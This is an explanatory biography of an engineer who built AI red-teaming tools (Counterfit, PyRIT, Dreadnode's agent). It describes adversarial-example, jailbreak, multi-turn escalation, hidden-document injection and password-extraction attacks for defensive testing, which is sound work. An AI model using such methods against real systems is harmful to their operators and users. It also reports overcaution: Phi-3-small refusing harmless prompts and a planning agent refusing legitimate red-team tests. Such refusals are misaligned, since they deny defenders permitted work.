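# Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda: engineering career and work on AI red teaming

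## Education, early work at Microsoft and the Counterfit tool

Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda is a software engineer who builds tools for attacking artificial intelligence (AI) systems to find their weaknesses. At Microsoft he worked on Counterfit, a program for testing machine learning models. He also co-wrote *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a later toolkit for testing systems that generate text and images. His latest documented employer is Dreadnode, an AI security company. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, May 2026) lists it as the affiliation of all three.

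### AI red teaming and adversarial examples

In *Red-teaming AI with CounterFit*, a 2021 episode of Microsoft's Security Unlocked podcast, host Natalia Godyla traced red teaming to military exercises in which one group plays the enemy to expose gaps in a strategy. Computer security practitioners adopted the idea, and AI red teamers apply it to AI systems, attacking them as an adversary would to find security and safety failures before others do.

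Dheekonda's early work was on models that classify or predict, such as image classifiers and fraud detectors, now called traditional machine learning. He later worked on generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video in response to a prompt. The characteristic attack on a traditional model is the adversarial example, an input changed slightly so that the model misclassifies it. In its guidance on AI threats, Microsoft describes a self-driving car that runs a stop sign because someone has shone light of a certain colour on the sign, so that the car's image recognition no longer registers it.

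Given an input x that a model f labels correctly, the attacker tries to find another input x′, as close to x as possible, such that f(x′) ≠ f(x). For pictures, "close" often means a small Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel.

How an attacker searches for x′ depends on their access to the model. In an open-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate which change to each pixel pushes the model fastest towards an error. In a closed-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs, and has to work out the model's behaviour from many queries. Most outsiders are limited to closed-box attacks because companies usually keep their models on their own servers.

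### Purdue and the Azure Trustworthy Machine Learning team

Dheekonda has a master's degree in computer science from Purdue University, according to an undated biography published by the RSA Conference, a large security industry event. The biography lists him as a Senior Software Engineer on Microsoft's Azure Trustworthy Machine Learning team and a core contributor to Counterfit. Public conference biographies and staff pages do not give his first degree, any earlier job or the year he joined Microsoft.

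Will Pearce, who led the team's red teaming, told Security Unlocked that his job was to attack machine learning models anywhere in the company. If a service was already on sale, he often signed up for it through the website of Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business, attacked it from there and sent its owners a report. For unfinished systems, or ones whose failure would be serious, the team first agreed on rules of engagement with the developers.

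Pearce came to this from conventional hacking. He had earlier been a senior consultant at Silent Break Security, where he carried out network operations and taught courses, according to InfoconDB's conference listing for his talk *Zen and the Art of Adversarial Machine Learning*. He said on the podcast that he had no formal training in data science and relied on colleagues who were experienced data scientists and machine learning engineers.

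### From attack scripts to Counterfit

Counterfit began as a way for Pearce to save time. Researchers had already published many attack algorithms, but mostly as libraries, which programmers have to call from their own code. Each library tended to handle only one or two kinds of data. Pearce was writing a separate script for every attack, which did not scale to the variety of models at Microsoft. By about nine months into the job, he had wrapped the scripts in a single command-line application modelled on the hacking tools he already knew. "I wrote it because I needed it," he told Security Unlocked, and he had not expected it to be so popular.

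Microsoft released the tool as an open-source project in May 2021. The podcast's hosts dated the announcement to 3 May, and Mackie (2021) covered it the next day in *Microsoft Counterfit Tool*. In the launch post, Microsoft described Counterfit as a generic automation layer over two existing libraries, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) and TextAttack, which specialises in language models. Counterfit let security staff choose, configure, run and log attacks from one place, with commands much like those of Metasploit, a standard program for testing computer networks. Because it was built on existing libraries, it therefore contributed little new mathematics.

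The launch post made three claims of flexibility:

- Counterfit is "environment agnostic": the model under test can run in any company's cloud, on an organisation's own machines or on a device.
- It is "model agnostic", because the tester writes a short piece of code that passes an input to the model and returns its answer. The attack needs nothing else, so the model's internal design can stay hidden.
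- It "strives to be" data agnostic, working on text, images or generic input.

Counterfit accepts many types of data, but each attack works only on some of them. The documentation in Microsoft's *Counterfit* repository lists 19 attacks for text, 13 for tabular data and 50 for images. Of the image attacks, 31 are ordinary distortions such as blurring or cropping. HopSkipJump, a well-known closed-box attack, can run against the sample models that read handwritten digits and detect credit card fraud, but not the one that classifies film reviews, because it makes small changes to numbers and that has no direct equivalent for words.

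### A worked example

*Using Microsoft Counterfit to create adversarial examples for Husky AI*, a post on the independent security blog Embrace the Red, describes using the tool to try to make a home-made image classifier identify a photograph of a plush toy rabbit as a husky.

The blogger first had to define the target, the model under attack. Counterfit generated a template with two functions to fill in. One loaded the model and a set of 1,316 sample pictures, each 128 pixels square. The other took a picture and returned two scores, for "husky" and "not husky". In a trial prediction, the classifier correctly scored the rabbit 0.02 for husky and 0.98 for not husky.

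The blogger then loaded ART and selected HopSkipJump. This attack needs only the model's final decision. It starts from a picture the model already mislabels, which can be random noise, and blends it towards the original until it reaches the boundary where the label flips. It then submits many slightly varied copies of that blended picture and notes which side of the boundary each one falls on. It uses the results to estimate which way the boundary slopes, moves to a mislabelled picture that looks more like the original, and repeats the process. The settings in the example allowed 50 rounds, with up to 1,000 queries per round to estimate the slope, so one altered picture can take thousands of queries.

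One command started the run, which quickly produced an adversarial version of the rabbit. The blogger called the picture "pretty strongly perturbed" and expected other settings to do better. Some other ART attacks crashed. The demonstration was easier than attacking a company's web service because the target code called a model file on the same machine, where queries are free and nobody monitors them.

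### Demand, use and later versions

Microsoft justified the release with a survey of 28 organisations, including Fortune 500 companies, governments, non-profits and smaller businesses, 25 of which indicated that they did not have the right tools to secure their AI systems. The sample is small, the launch post does not explain how Microsoft chose it, and the company was releasing a tool to meet the need it had found. The figure is reasonable evidence that such tools were scarce in 2021, but much weaker evidence about businesses in general, and it does not show how often anyone attacked these systems. Pearce told Security Unlocked that machine learning was "not really on the radar of attackers" and that the aim was to get ahead of them.

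Microsoft said it routinely used Counterfit against its own production services, but it published no count of the weaknesses found. When the podcast's hosts asked for success stories from outside, Pearce had none to offer, but he described a test on expense fraud in which changing one digit on a receipt turned a $20 claim into a $30 one. He also said that impact was hard to demonstrate in this field, because a model mistaking a picture of a dog for a cat usually doesn't alarm managers the way a stolen database does.

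The first release covered only evasion, the family of attacks that includes adversarial examples. Seven months later, Microsoft announced a much larger version in *Best practices for AI security risk management* (2021). It added open-box attacks, support for HTML and Windows program files, and three more threats: model inversion, which reconstructs training data from a model's answers; inference attacks, which reveal facts about that data, such as whether it included a particular person's record; and extraction, which copies the model.

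The name Counterfit refers to model extraction. Data scientists "fit" a model to data, so to steal one is to "counterfit" it. Before joining Microsoft, Pearce had studied a spam filter that leaked its scores in the headers of returned emails. He and his collaborators sent it a large public collection of emails from the energy company Enron, recorded the score for each and trained their own model to imitate the filter. They used the copy to learn which words the filter treated as good or bad.

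Neither of Microsoft's 2021 feature lists for Counterfit includes data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, although Mackie reported that Microsoft's guidance ranked it as the greatest threat to machine learning systems. In 2026, Dheekonda and colleagues nevertheless wrote that Counterfit supported poisoning attacks.

In March 2023 MITRE (2023), a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, announced Arsenal, a plug-in it had developed with Microsoft. Arsenal connected Counterfit to CALDERA, MITRE's software for simulating attacks on networks, and used techniques from ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI.

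Dheekonda and Pearce later became less satisfied with Counterfit. Microsoft had promoted it in 2021 as a way to make published attacks accessible to security staff. Five years later, Dheekonda and colleagues wrote that using it well required a deep understanding of the types of attack and manual tuning for each type of data, which made it inaccessible to non-experts. They were introducing a rival product at the time, but the husky example partly supports their criticism, since the blogger had to write Python, debug image formats and experiment with settings.

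### Dheekonda's part in Counterfit

Accounts of who made Counterfit differ. On Security Unlocked, Pearce described it as his own creation, and the hosts said he and his colleague Ram Shankar Siva Kumar had written the launch post. Nobody in the episode mentioned Dheekonda. In the text of the post, Microsoft said the tool grew out of its own need to test its systems, and credited no individual developer. But Dheekonda and colleagues cite the tool as "Dheekonda et al., 2021", with Pearce second, followed by Hyrum Anderson, then a principal architect at Microsoft, and Siva Kumar. The repository's documentation has no author list or recommended citation that could settle the order.

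Pearce probably started the tool, and Dheekonda probably did substantial work on it as part of a team. Pearce's account is first-hand, detailed and from the year of release, and it makes another originator unlikely. The citation that lists Dheekonda first comes from Dheekonda himself, which would ordinarily count against it, but Pearce co-wrote the same paper and so put his name to a reference that lists Dheekonda ahead of him. The two accounts may describe different periods. In 2021 Pearce said that he was not yet doing more bug fixes than attacks, but he expected the project to need a developer soon for maintenance and new features. Microsoft expanded the tool a great deal afterwards. It is not publicly known whether Dheekonda filled that role or which parts of the tool he wrote.

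Pearce spoke publicly about attacking machine learning in this period, but no programme page confirms that Dheekonda gave a talk on Counterfit at the RSA or Black Hat conferences.

### Patents on detecting attacks

When asked how Counterfit protected a model from theft, Pearce said that it didn't, because it was an offensive tool. Defenders could use it to scan a model, fix the problems it found and scan again. Dheekonda's patents with the same colleagues cover how a company can detect attacks like those Counterfit runs.

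The *Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda* page on Patent Leaderboard, a site that compiles patent records, lists two US patents whose shared title begins "Detecting an algorithmic attack against a hosted AI system". His co-inventors on both are Anderson, Pearce, Ricky Dee Loynd, James David McCaffrey and Siva Kumar. The page dates number 12,072,974 to 27 August 2024 and number 12,361,125 to 15 July 2025. Dheekonda and colleagues give 10 December 2024 for the second. US patents are numbered consecutively, and the gap of some 288,000 between these two represents most of a year's output, so the second cannot have been issued in December 2024 if the first patent's date is right.

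Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) had already set out the reasoning behind this kind of defence in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*. They pointed out that earlier defences were designed as if each input had to be judged in isolation. A company that hosts its model as a remote service can also keep a record of earlier inputs. In the husky example, any single picture of the rabbit might pass for a poor photograph, but thousands of nearly identical pictures clustered around the point where the classifier's label changes are much harder to explain as normal use.

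According to the summary by Dheekonda and colleagues, the patented approach analyses patterns in a hosted system's inputs and outputs while the system is running. It looks for signs of evasion and of attempts to copy the model, using classifiers that work on measured features of the traffic as well as transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. It needs no access to the internals of the model it protects, so an operator could add it to an existing service. (This is the inventors' description; a patent's legal scope depends on its claims.)

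Counterfit keeps a similar record from the attacker's side, logging every input it sends and every output it receives. Pearce suggested in 2021 that organisations could use those logs to develop ways of detecting attacks. Such monitoring can miss an attacker who already has a good copy of the model, because they can prepare an adversarial example offline and submit only the finished image, leaving no run of similar queries to find.

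## PyRIT and the Microsoft AI Red Team

By February 2024 Dheekonda was building tools for the Microsoft AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI models and products before and after release. On 22 February, Microsoft (2024) announced PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Toolkit, and credited him as one of four engineers on it. No public page gives the date he joined the red team or explains how he moved there from the Azure Trustworthy Machine Learning team. One link between the two teams is Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, his Counterfit colleague and co-inventor, who founded the red team.

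Microsoft dates the red team's formation to 2018, three years before it released Counterfit. Some members run the tests and others write the testing software. The Talk Python podcast episode *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT* featured Tori Westerhoff, who leads operations, and Roman Lutz, a tooling engineer. Most of Dheekonda's documented work for the team is also on tooling.

### Why the team replaced Counterfit

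Microsoft said in the announcement that Counterfit was still useful for traditional machine learning, but gave three reasons why it did not meet the red team's needs for generative AI.

A generative system can give different answers to the same input. Some of the variation comes from the model and some from the software around it, which may call different plug-ins from one run to the next. A tester therefore learns little from a single refusal. Counterfit's attacks mostly assumed more consistent behaviour. HopSkipJump, for example, works well only if the same picture keeps getting the same label.

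Generative systems also vary more in design. Some are standalone chatbots and others are features inside an existing program, and they may handle text, images, audio or video.

The third reason was the range of harms. Red teams had mainly looked for security failures in traditional models. A generative system can also produce violent, unfair or made-up content without a security breach, and Microsoft wanted to test for both kinds of failure at once. This makes success harder to define, because someone has to judge whether a paragraph of text is harmful, while a test of a classifier can simply check whether its label changed.

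Because of these differences, a tester looking for one type of harm in one interface may have to try several strategies several times each, then start again for the next harm. Microsoft reported that in an exercise on one of its Copilot AI assistants, the team generated several thousand malicious prompts and scored the answers in hours instead of weeks. The gain in speed is credible, but Microsoft did not publish how many real weaknesses the exercise found or how many a manual test would have caught.

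PyRIT started in 2022 as a set of one-off scripts, much as Counterfit had, and the team added features as it needed them for its operations. Microsoft acknowledged earlier work on the same problem, including the open-source tool garak and PAIR, an academic method in which one language model attacks another.

### How a message passes through PyRIT

PyRIT has six main components. Suppose a bank runs a customer service chatbot instructed to discuss only banking, and a tester wants to know whether it will give a pancake recipe.

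The test begins with a **dataset**, which holds the request for a recipe and any other requests the tester wants to try. A dataset can also hold templates, reusable text with a gap for the request. Many templates are jailbreaks, inputs that get a generative model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse. The pancake test doesn't need a jailbreak, but the first public release included some well-known ones.

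Next, a **converter** rewrites the prompt before it reaches the chatbot. The tester might use one to translate the request into Spanish to see whether the chatbot follows its instructions less strictly in another language. Converters can be chained, so a second one could turn the Spanish text into a Word document or lay it over an image.

PyRIT then sends the result to the **target**, in this case the bank's chatbot. Each type of target has its own connecting code, which might call a web service or operate a chat page through an automated browser. Targets can also be systems other than language models, such as storage accounts. To test whether an assistant obeys instructions hidden in a document, PyRIT can send the document to a storage account and then direct the assistant to it.

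Suppose the chatbot answers in Spanish with a list of ingredients. A **scorer**, which is a rule or model, then judges whether the response counts as a successful attack. A rule that searched for the English word "flour" would miss it, so the tester would do better to ask a second language model whether the answer contains a recipe. Other scorers rate an answer on a scale, call a content filter or ask a person.

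**Memory** is the database that records the original request, the Spanish version, the answer and the score. PyRIT also has to look up earlier messages there to construct a follow-up to a language model properly.

The **orchestrator** runs the whole sequence and decides what to do next. *Architecture*, a page of PyRIT's earlier documentation, calls it the "least defined component" because attacks can loop back, modify their own prompts or upload files for later use. The developers designed the other parts to be interchangeable, so the tester could keep the recipe request and the scorer, swap in an airline's chatbot and rerun the test.

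### Single-turn and multi-turn testing

In a single-turn test, the orchestrator sends one message, has the answer scored and stops. This is fast, and a tester can send thousands of messages this way.

In a multi-turn test, the orchestrator gives another language model an objective and has it play the attacker in a conversation with the target. If the bank's chatbot refuses to provide a recipe, the attacker model responds with a new message, perhaps asking about a loan for a café before turning to the café's menu. The exchange continues until the scorer reports success or the orchestrator reaches its limit on turns. Microsoft considered this more realistic, since people rephrase and persist, but it takes more computing time. It also adds a source of error, because the attacker, the target and often the scorer are all language models whose output varies.

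PyRIT version 0.4.0 added orchestrators for two attacks, Crescendo and Tree of Attacks with Pruning. Crescendo, developed by Microsoft researchers, begins with seemingly harmless messages and gradually escalates over multiple turns. Tree of Attacks with Pruning explores several lines of conversation and drops the unpromising ones.

### The Gandalf test

Lopez Munoz and colleagues demonstrated the multi-turn loop on Gandalf, an online game from the security company Lakera. The player tries to talk a chatbot into revealing a secret password, and the defences get stronger at each level. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the attacker, PyRIT extracted the passwords for the first four of the ten levels.

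Gandalf is a convenient test because a password is either right or wrong, so the result doesn't depend on a scorer's opinion of harm. But the demonstration was a proof of concept on Gandalf's four easiest levels. It didn't compare PyRIT with human players, another tool or a simple script using the same attacker model, so it can't show how much PyRIT's design contributed.

### Phi-3 and the "break-fix" cycle

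The second demonstration involved a real release, Phi-3, a family of small language models that Microsoft began publishing in April 2024. The smallest can run on a phone. Lopez Munoz and colleagues reported that the red team spent six weeks testing candidate versions across 15 categories of harm.

Haider, Perez-Becker, Portet and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, described the process as a "break-fix" cycle with five stages:

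1. The model developers assembled training data on safety, adding new examples in response to the red team's feedback.
2. They trained the model on example answers and on preferences between answers.
3. They ran benchmarks and chose which candidates to send to the red team.
4. The red team, working independently of the developers, attacked those candidates.
5. The findings and the benchmark results identified weaknesses to address in the next round of training.

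The red team ran single-turn and multi-turn tests for two kinds of adversary. A "low-skilled" adversary asks directly for harmful content, while an "intermediate" one disguises the request with common encodings or uses published jailbreaks. For the low-skilled adversary's multi-turn tests, PyRIT used GPT-4 as the attacker, over five or eight turns. People carried out the intermediate adversary's multi-turn tests by hand, including some in the style of Crescendo. This was the most sophisticated of the four scenarios and the only one the team did not automate. Team members checked PyRIT's scores by hand and corrected them where necessary.

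To measure the overall effect, Haider and colleagues gave the red team's prompts to Phi-3 models before and after several rounds of the cycle. Harmful content fell by 75% on average. The researchers cautioned that their percentages of harmful answers are inflated because the red team had written the prompts to elicit harm. Ordinary users would see far fewer such answers both before and after.

That caveat affects the two levels more than the fall between them. A bigger problem with the 75% figure is that the prompts came from the team whose findings shaped the training data. The models may have improved most on attacks the team had already thought of, and the result is little evidence of how they handle new ones. Haider and colleagues also argued that repeated rounds of training fix more problems than a single round usually can. This is plausible, but they compared the final models with models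 that had no safety training, not with models that had received it all in a single round. They also did not separate what PyRIT found from what people found.

Safety training made the models less useful. On XSTest, a public benchmark of 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, the mid-sized Phi-3-small refused 96.5% of the harmful prompts but also 26.4% of the harmless ones. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 refused 81.5% of the harmful prompts and 2.4% of the harmless ones.

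In August 2024 Microsoft announced a successor, Phi-3.5, which supported more languages. The red team tested one of its models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. This time they worked entirely by hand with fluent speakers, because there was little precedent for such testing. The model usually refused direct requests and resisted common jailbreaks in all four languages, but multi-turn role-playing still got it to produce sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech in each of them.

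### Automation and human judgment

In January 2025 the red team set out its general views in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), with Dheekonda as the twelfth of 26 authors. The paper drew on more than 80 operations covering over 100 products, although three months earlier Lopez Munoz and colleagues had put the number of operations at more than 100. The fourth of its eight lessons is that automation helps a team cover more of the possible risks, because testers can send many more prompts and repeat them often enough to see how a variable system tends to behave. The fifth is that people remain crucial. Specialists have to judge answers on subjects such as medicine, where a language model may be an unreliable scorer, and people who know a language and culture have to decide what would be harmful there. Some questions, such as how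 a chatbot's answer would affect a user in distress, require emotional intelligence. The Phi-3 work fits this view, since the team relied on people to correct scores and to run the more difficult conversations.

### PyRIT since 2025

Microsoft later built PyRIT into a commercial service. Microsoft's *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent* (2025) announced a preview of an automated tester that runs on PyRIT in Azure AI Foundry, the company's platform for building AI applications. The open-source toolkit also kept growing, and *Securing Your AI Agents Before They Ship* (vsriramdas, 2026), a post on a Microsoft blog, counted more than 53 datasets, more than 70 converters and six attack strategies. The post described PyRIT as a set of building blocks that users still had to assemble into a working process. Dheekonda and colleagues, by then at Dreadnode, made a related criticism in 2026, that operators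 have to configure and run such tools themselves instead of stating a goal in plain language.

PyRIT 1.0.0 came out on 24 July 2026 and version 1.1.0 on 4 September, according to *PyRIT Assess*, a review by the consultancy Rubinlake. Version 1.0.0 renamed core concepts and changed the structure of the memory database, so users of older versions have to adapt their scripts and stored results. Rubinlake also warned that PyRIT's scores still include false positives, which someone has to review. The project's page on PyPI, the main public index of Python software, now offers version 1.2.1, which includes a command-line scanner and a graphical interface as well as the programming framework. Microsoft calls orchestrators "attacks" in its current documentation, but a message still takes much the same route.

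### Who built PyRIT

According to Microsoft's announcement and his own biography, Gary Lopez created the project. He is the first author of the 2024 PyRIT paper, under his full surname, Lopez Munoz. The announcement lists four people under engineering: Richard Lundeen, Lutz, Dheekonda and Amanda Minnich. Minnich is the second author of both the PyRIT paper and the paper on 100 products. The announcement lists Siva Kumar under "broader involvement".

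Dheekonda is fifth of the 20 authors on the PyRIT paper. This is consistent with a substantial role, but author order doesn't show which parts he designed or wrote. The project's release notes are more specific because they name the account behind each change. Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software, reproduces the notes for each version up to 0.9.0 on its page *Recent Releases of pyrit*.

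He contributed most consistently to PyRIT's memory. For version 0.1.2, which moved PyRIT's records from a simple file to a local database, he added what the release notes call "scalable and efficient memory". For version 0.5.0, he added the option of a central Azure database that a team can share, and changed how the database stored text so that it could handle languages other than English. He then fixed faults in how PyRIT logged in to that database.

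He also added a target for a model that accepts images, a common system for handling errors, and support for starting prompts that combine several media. He wrote at least one converter, which puts spaces between characters, and fixed bugs in other contributors' orchestrators for Crescendo and Tree of Attacks. He published versions 0.4.0 and 0.5.2. This work suggests that he mainly built the infrastructure that attacks run on, though the notes cover only public code. Haider and colleagues also list him among 17 red team contributors to the Phi-3 work, but don't give individual roles.

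By about mid-2025, Ecosyste.ms had counted 608 commits, or saved changes to the code, from 75 people. Dheekonda had made 44, the fourth-highest number, behind Lundeen with 164, Lutz with 100 and Nina Chikanov with 45. Such counts are a poor measure of importance, because a commit can be anything from a spelling correction to a whole new component. They also leave out design discussions, code review and any work done before the code became public. Lopez, who created PyRIT, had only seven commits. The release notes for versions 0.7.0 to 0.9.0 list no changes by Dheekonda.

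## Dreadnode and the automation of red teaming

By May 2026 Dheekonda had joined Dreadnode, where he again worked with Will Pearce, who had led red teaming on his Azure team. Pearce founded the company with Nick Landers, according to *Dreadnode*, an investment announcement by the venture capital firm Decibel. No company page or talk biography gives Dheekonda's title at Dreadnode or his starting date. He appears to have moved between January 2025, when Microsoft's paper on 100 products named him as an author, and May 2026. His RSA Conference biography still lists the Microsoft job.

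The main public record of his work at the company is *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, a paper he wrote with Pearce and Landers. It describes an AI agent that sets up and carries out red team tests on request. The agent is a language model that can write and run programs as well as answer questions.

### The case for an agent

Dheekonda and colleagues argue that red teams now have enough attack techniques, but spend their time choosing among them, writing code to connect an attack to a target and a scorer, collecting the results, and rebuilding the test if it finds little. In an interview for Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, Dheekonda called much of this a "brute-force engineering exercise" and said he wanted operators to focus on how the target behaves and which risks they have covered.

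In May 2026 Dreadnode's library had more than 45 attacks, 130 scorers and 450 transforms (PyRIT calls these converters). Pairing each attack with just one transform at a time gives over 20,000 combinations to choose from. PyRIT's six attack strategies and roughly 70 converters give about 420, so part of the problem the agent solves comes from the size of Dreadnode's own library.

### How the agent runs a test

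In the earlier example of the bank's chatbot and the pancake recipe, a PyRIT user would write code to join the parts of the test. A user of Dreadnode's agent would instead open a text window and type the goal, "Find out whether this chatbot will hand out recipes, in English or in Spanish."

The agent chooses the attack, any transforms, the number of rounds, and the models that will act as attacker and judge. It then writes a Python script that uses Dreadnode's open-source library. The user can read, change or rerun the script, which matters because the agent may have misunderstood the goal.

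The script logs every prompt, transform, response and score as it runs. The judge model gives each answer a score from 0 to 1 for how fully the target complied. Dreadnode's platform then sorts the results by severity, based on the score and the type of harm, and labels them with entries from public standards such as MITRE's ATLAS. The user can ask for another round, perhaps a longer conversation with the same chatbot, without describing the target or goal again.

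Finally, a person reviews the results. Reviewers can open the prompt and answer behind any result, change its classification, and record a reason. The platform then recalculates the totals.

The user may still need to know something about attacks. In the paper's sample instruction, the user names the technique, the target and the number of rounds, so the agent mainly writes and runs the code. Dheekonda and colleagues say the agent can also recommend a technique to someone who is unsure, but they did not test how good its recommendations are.

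### One loop for classifiers and language models

Counterfit was built for classifiers and PyRIT for generative systems. Dheekonda and colleagues cover both by treating every attack as a loop of proposing an input, evaluating it on the target, scoring the result and refining the input.

HopSkipJump, the attack in the husky example, and multi-turn attacks on chatbots both fit this pattern. The loop searches for an input x that maximizes the score s(x, f(x)), where f is the target. For HopSkipJump, a mislabelled picture scores higher the closer it is to the original. For a chatbot, the score is the judge's rating of the answer.

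Sharing the loop saves programming because both kinds of attack can use the same logging and reporting code. The scores are still not equally reliable, because a chatbot's answers need a judge.

The paper tests only the generative half of the design. Its catalogue had four closed-box attacks on classifiers, but the case study used none of them. The platform may have expanded its range of attacks since then. The *Overview Dashboard* page of Dreadnode's current documentation lists result categories for evasion, model extraction, model inversion and membership inference, the same families that Counterfit covered by the end of 2021.

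### The test on Llama 4 Scout

The case study's target was Llama 4 Scout, an open model that Meta released in April 2025. The operator described the objectives in plain language and wrote no code. The agent pursued 68 goals involving harmful content or unfair bias, using three types of attack, each either with one of four transforms or with none. Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, wrote the attacking prompts and also judged the answers. (Help Net Security gives the model as Kimi 2.5.)

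The agent ran 674 attacks in about three hours. Each attack is one run of a technique against one goal and can contain many trials, or individual attempts. The agent ran 7,727 trials in total, about 11 per attack. Trying every combination of goal, attack type and transform would have taken 1,020 attacks, so the agent covered at most two-thirds of the combinations.

### What the 85% success rate counts

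Dheekonda and colleagues report an attack success rate of 85%, which is 573 "findings" divided by 674 attacks. According to *Overview Dashboard*, the rate includes every result with a score of at least 0.3. Dreadnode describes the lowest group it counts, from 0.3 up to 0.5, as "minimal compliance". Stricter definitions give much lower rates from the same test:

| What counts as a success | Attacks | Share of 674 |
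|---|---|---|
| Any finding (score of 0.3 or more) | 573 | 85.0% |
| A full or partial jailbreak | 421 | 62.5% |
| A full jailbreak | 401 | 59.5% |
| A finding rated critical | 232 | 34.4% |

The 85% success rate must include at least 152 attacks that Dreadnode's own system classed as refusals. The paper sorts all 674 attacks into 401 jailbreaks, 20 partial successes and 253 refusals, so at most 421 of the 573 findings behind the 85% were jailbreaks or partial successes. Exactly 152 findings were rated low in severity, and that group probably consists entirely of refusals. Under the platform's current rules, a result that a reviewer reclassifies as a refusal no longer counts as a success. If reviewers had reclassified all 152, the reported rate would have been 62.5%.

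The full-jailbreak rate of 59.5% is the better summary. If the judge was right, it is still a poor result for Llama 4 Scout. However, Help Net Security pointed out that a test of a mid-sized open model from 2025 provides little evidence about the leading models of 2026.

The paper also gives success rates of 100%, 100% and 96% for the three attack types. These cannot be shares of the same 674 attacks, because the overall success rate is lower than all three. They probably come from a much smaller run. Dreadnode's *Analytics & Reporting* gives the same percentages in an example with ten goals, where the attack types used about 94, 86 and 254 trials. Divided by ten, those counts match the paper's averages of 9.4, 8.6 and 25.4 trials per goal. Over 68 goals, those averages would add up to about 2,950 trials, far fewer than 7,727. It is unclear what the percentages measure even in the smaller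 run, since 96% cannot be a share of ten goals.

Dreadnode's documentation also has a second definition of attack success rate, given in *Assessments*, as the share of trials that achieved the goal. An attack that failed ten times and worked on the eleventh would count as 100% by attack but 9% by trial. Anyone comparing two of Dreadnode's percentages has to check which unit each one uses.

### How far to trust the judge

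All these figures depend on Kimi K2, which both wrote the attack prompts and scored the answers. If the model misinterprets a goal, it may write prompts for the wrong goal and then give high scores to answers that meet it.

Repeated attempts also magnify a judge's small errors. If a judge wrongly marks 2% of refusals as successes, and an attack makes 11 independent attempts, all refused, and keeps the highest-scoring one, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.98¹¹, or about 20%. The real error rate is unknown and the attempts in a real attack are not independent, but a judge that is accurate on single answers can still be unreliable on whole attacks.

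Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that automated judges can overstate severity, for example by scoring an answer with safety disclaimers as a full jailbreak when it is only a partial one. Their remedy is human review, but they do not report how many of the 573 findings a person checked or how many changed as a result. In the Phi-3 work, by contrast, people checked PyRIT's scores.

### Do weeks become hours?

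The paper's broadest claim is that the agent reduces weeks of work to hours. Dheekonda and colleagues write that the three-hour case study "directly validates" this, but they did not time anyone doing the same work without the agent. An expert using PyRIT might have needed anywhere from an afternoon to two weeks to set up those three attacks.

The three hours mostly reflect how fast computers can exchange messages. The test ran about 43 trials a minute, which an ordinary script can also do. Any time the agent saved would be in setting up the test and sorting the results, and the paper doesn't report separate times for those stages.

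Microsoft had made a similar claim for PyRIT after its Copilot exercise. Both claims could be true, since PyRIT replaced writing and sending prompts by hand, while the agent replaces the programming that PyRIT requires. But both estimates of "weeks" come from the people who built the tools. Pearce, Landers and Dheekonda also have a commercial interest in their claim, because using the agent requires access to Dreadnode's platform.

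They narrow the claim in the limitations section. The test was quick partly because it used few attacks, transforms and types of harm, and they say that comprehensive assessments take days, based on their internal work. They also acknowledge that they have not compared the agent's choice of strategy with an expert's, which would require a controlled experiment. The agent probably saves time for people who cannot program, and may well do so for experts, but the size of the saving is unknown.

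### Dheekonda's replies on people, refusals and misuse

Dheekonda told Help Net Security that skilled people still do better than the agent at long chains of reasoning, social engineering that depends heavily on context, new combinations of exploits, and systems with little history of attacks. In the paper, he and his co-authors say that people should decide what to test and which risks are acceptable, while the agent writes the code. This is close to the view in Microsoft's paper on red teaming 100 products.

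Unlike ordinary scripts, agents may refuse to do the work. The model that plans the tests has also had safety training, and Dheekonda said he had seen it refuse legitimate tests because it classified the operator's goal as harmful. Help Net Security reported that this was why the study used Kimi. Such refusals are likely to be most common for the most dangerous subjects, where a gap in testing matters most. Dreadnode's evaluations on child safety and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons were still in progress at the time.

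The paper reproduces some of Llama 4 Scout's harmful answers. Dheekonda confirmed that he had not coordinated disclosure with Meta before publishing them, and said the work was mainly for awareness and research demonstration. He had not checked whether later versions of the model resist the same attacks.

Asked about misuse, he argued that the techniques are already public and that the greater danger is defenders failing to test their systems before attackers do. He also accepted that the agent lets people who can't script do work that used to require scripting. His defence is convincing for the individual techniques but weaker for the agent. According to the paper, assembling public techniques is the slow and difficult part for defenders. It is presumably slow and difficult for attackers too, so a tool that removes that difficulty helps both.

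### Dreadnode's earlier evidence for automation

Dheekonda and colleagues support their case with an earlier Dreadnode study, *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025), whose authors included Pearce and Landers but not Dheekonda. It analysed 400 days of activity on Crucible, Dreadnode's free site of AI hacking puzzles. The data covered 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 puzzles involving language models, many of which resembled the Gandalf game. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%.

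Those percentages count one user's whole effort on one puzzle as a single unit, however many messages it took. Only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded. Users automated at least part of the work in 347 efforts, about 5% of the total. In 160 of these, they used only automation and solved the puzzle 76.9% of the time. In the other 187, they mixed automated and manual sessions and solved it 63.1% of the time.

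Automation correlated with success in the study, but this is weak evidence that automation caused the success. Users chose whether to automate, and those who wrote scripts were probably more skilled or more determined. The labelling adds to the problem, because Mulla and colleagues initially classed sessions of ten or fewer messages as manual and those of more than 1,000 as automated. Someone who typed two messages before losing interest would therefore usually count as a manual failure, while a very persistent user would count as automated.

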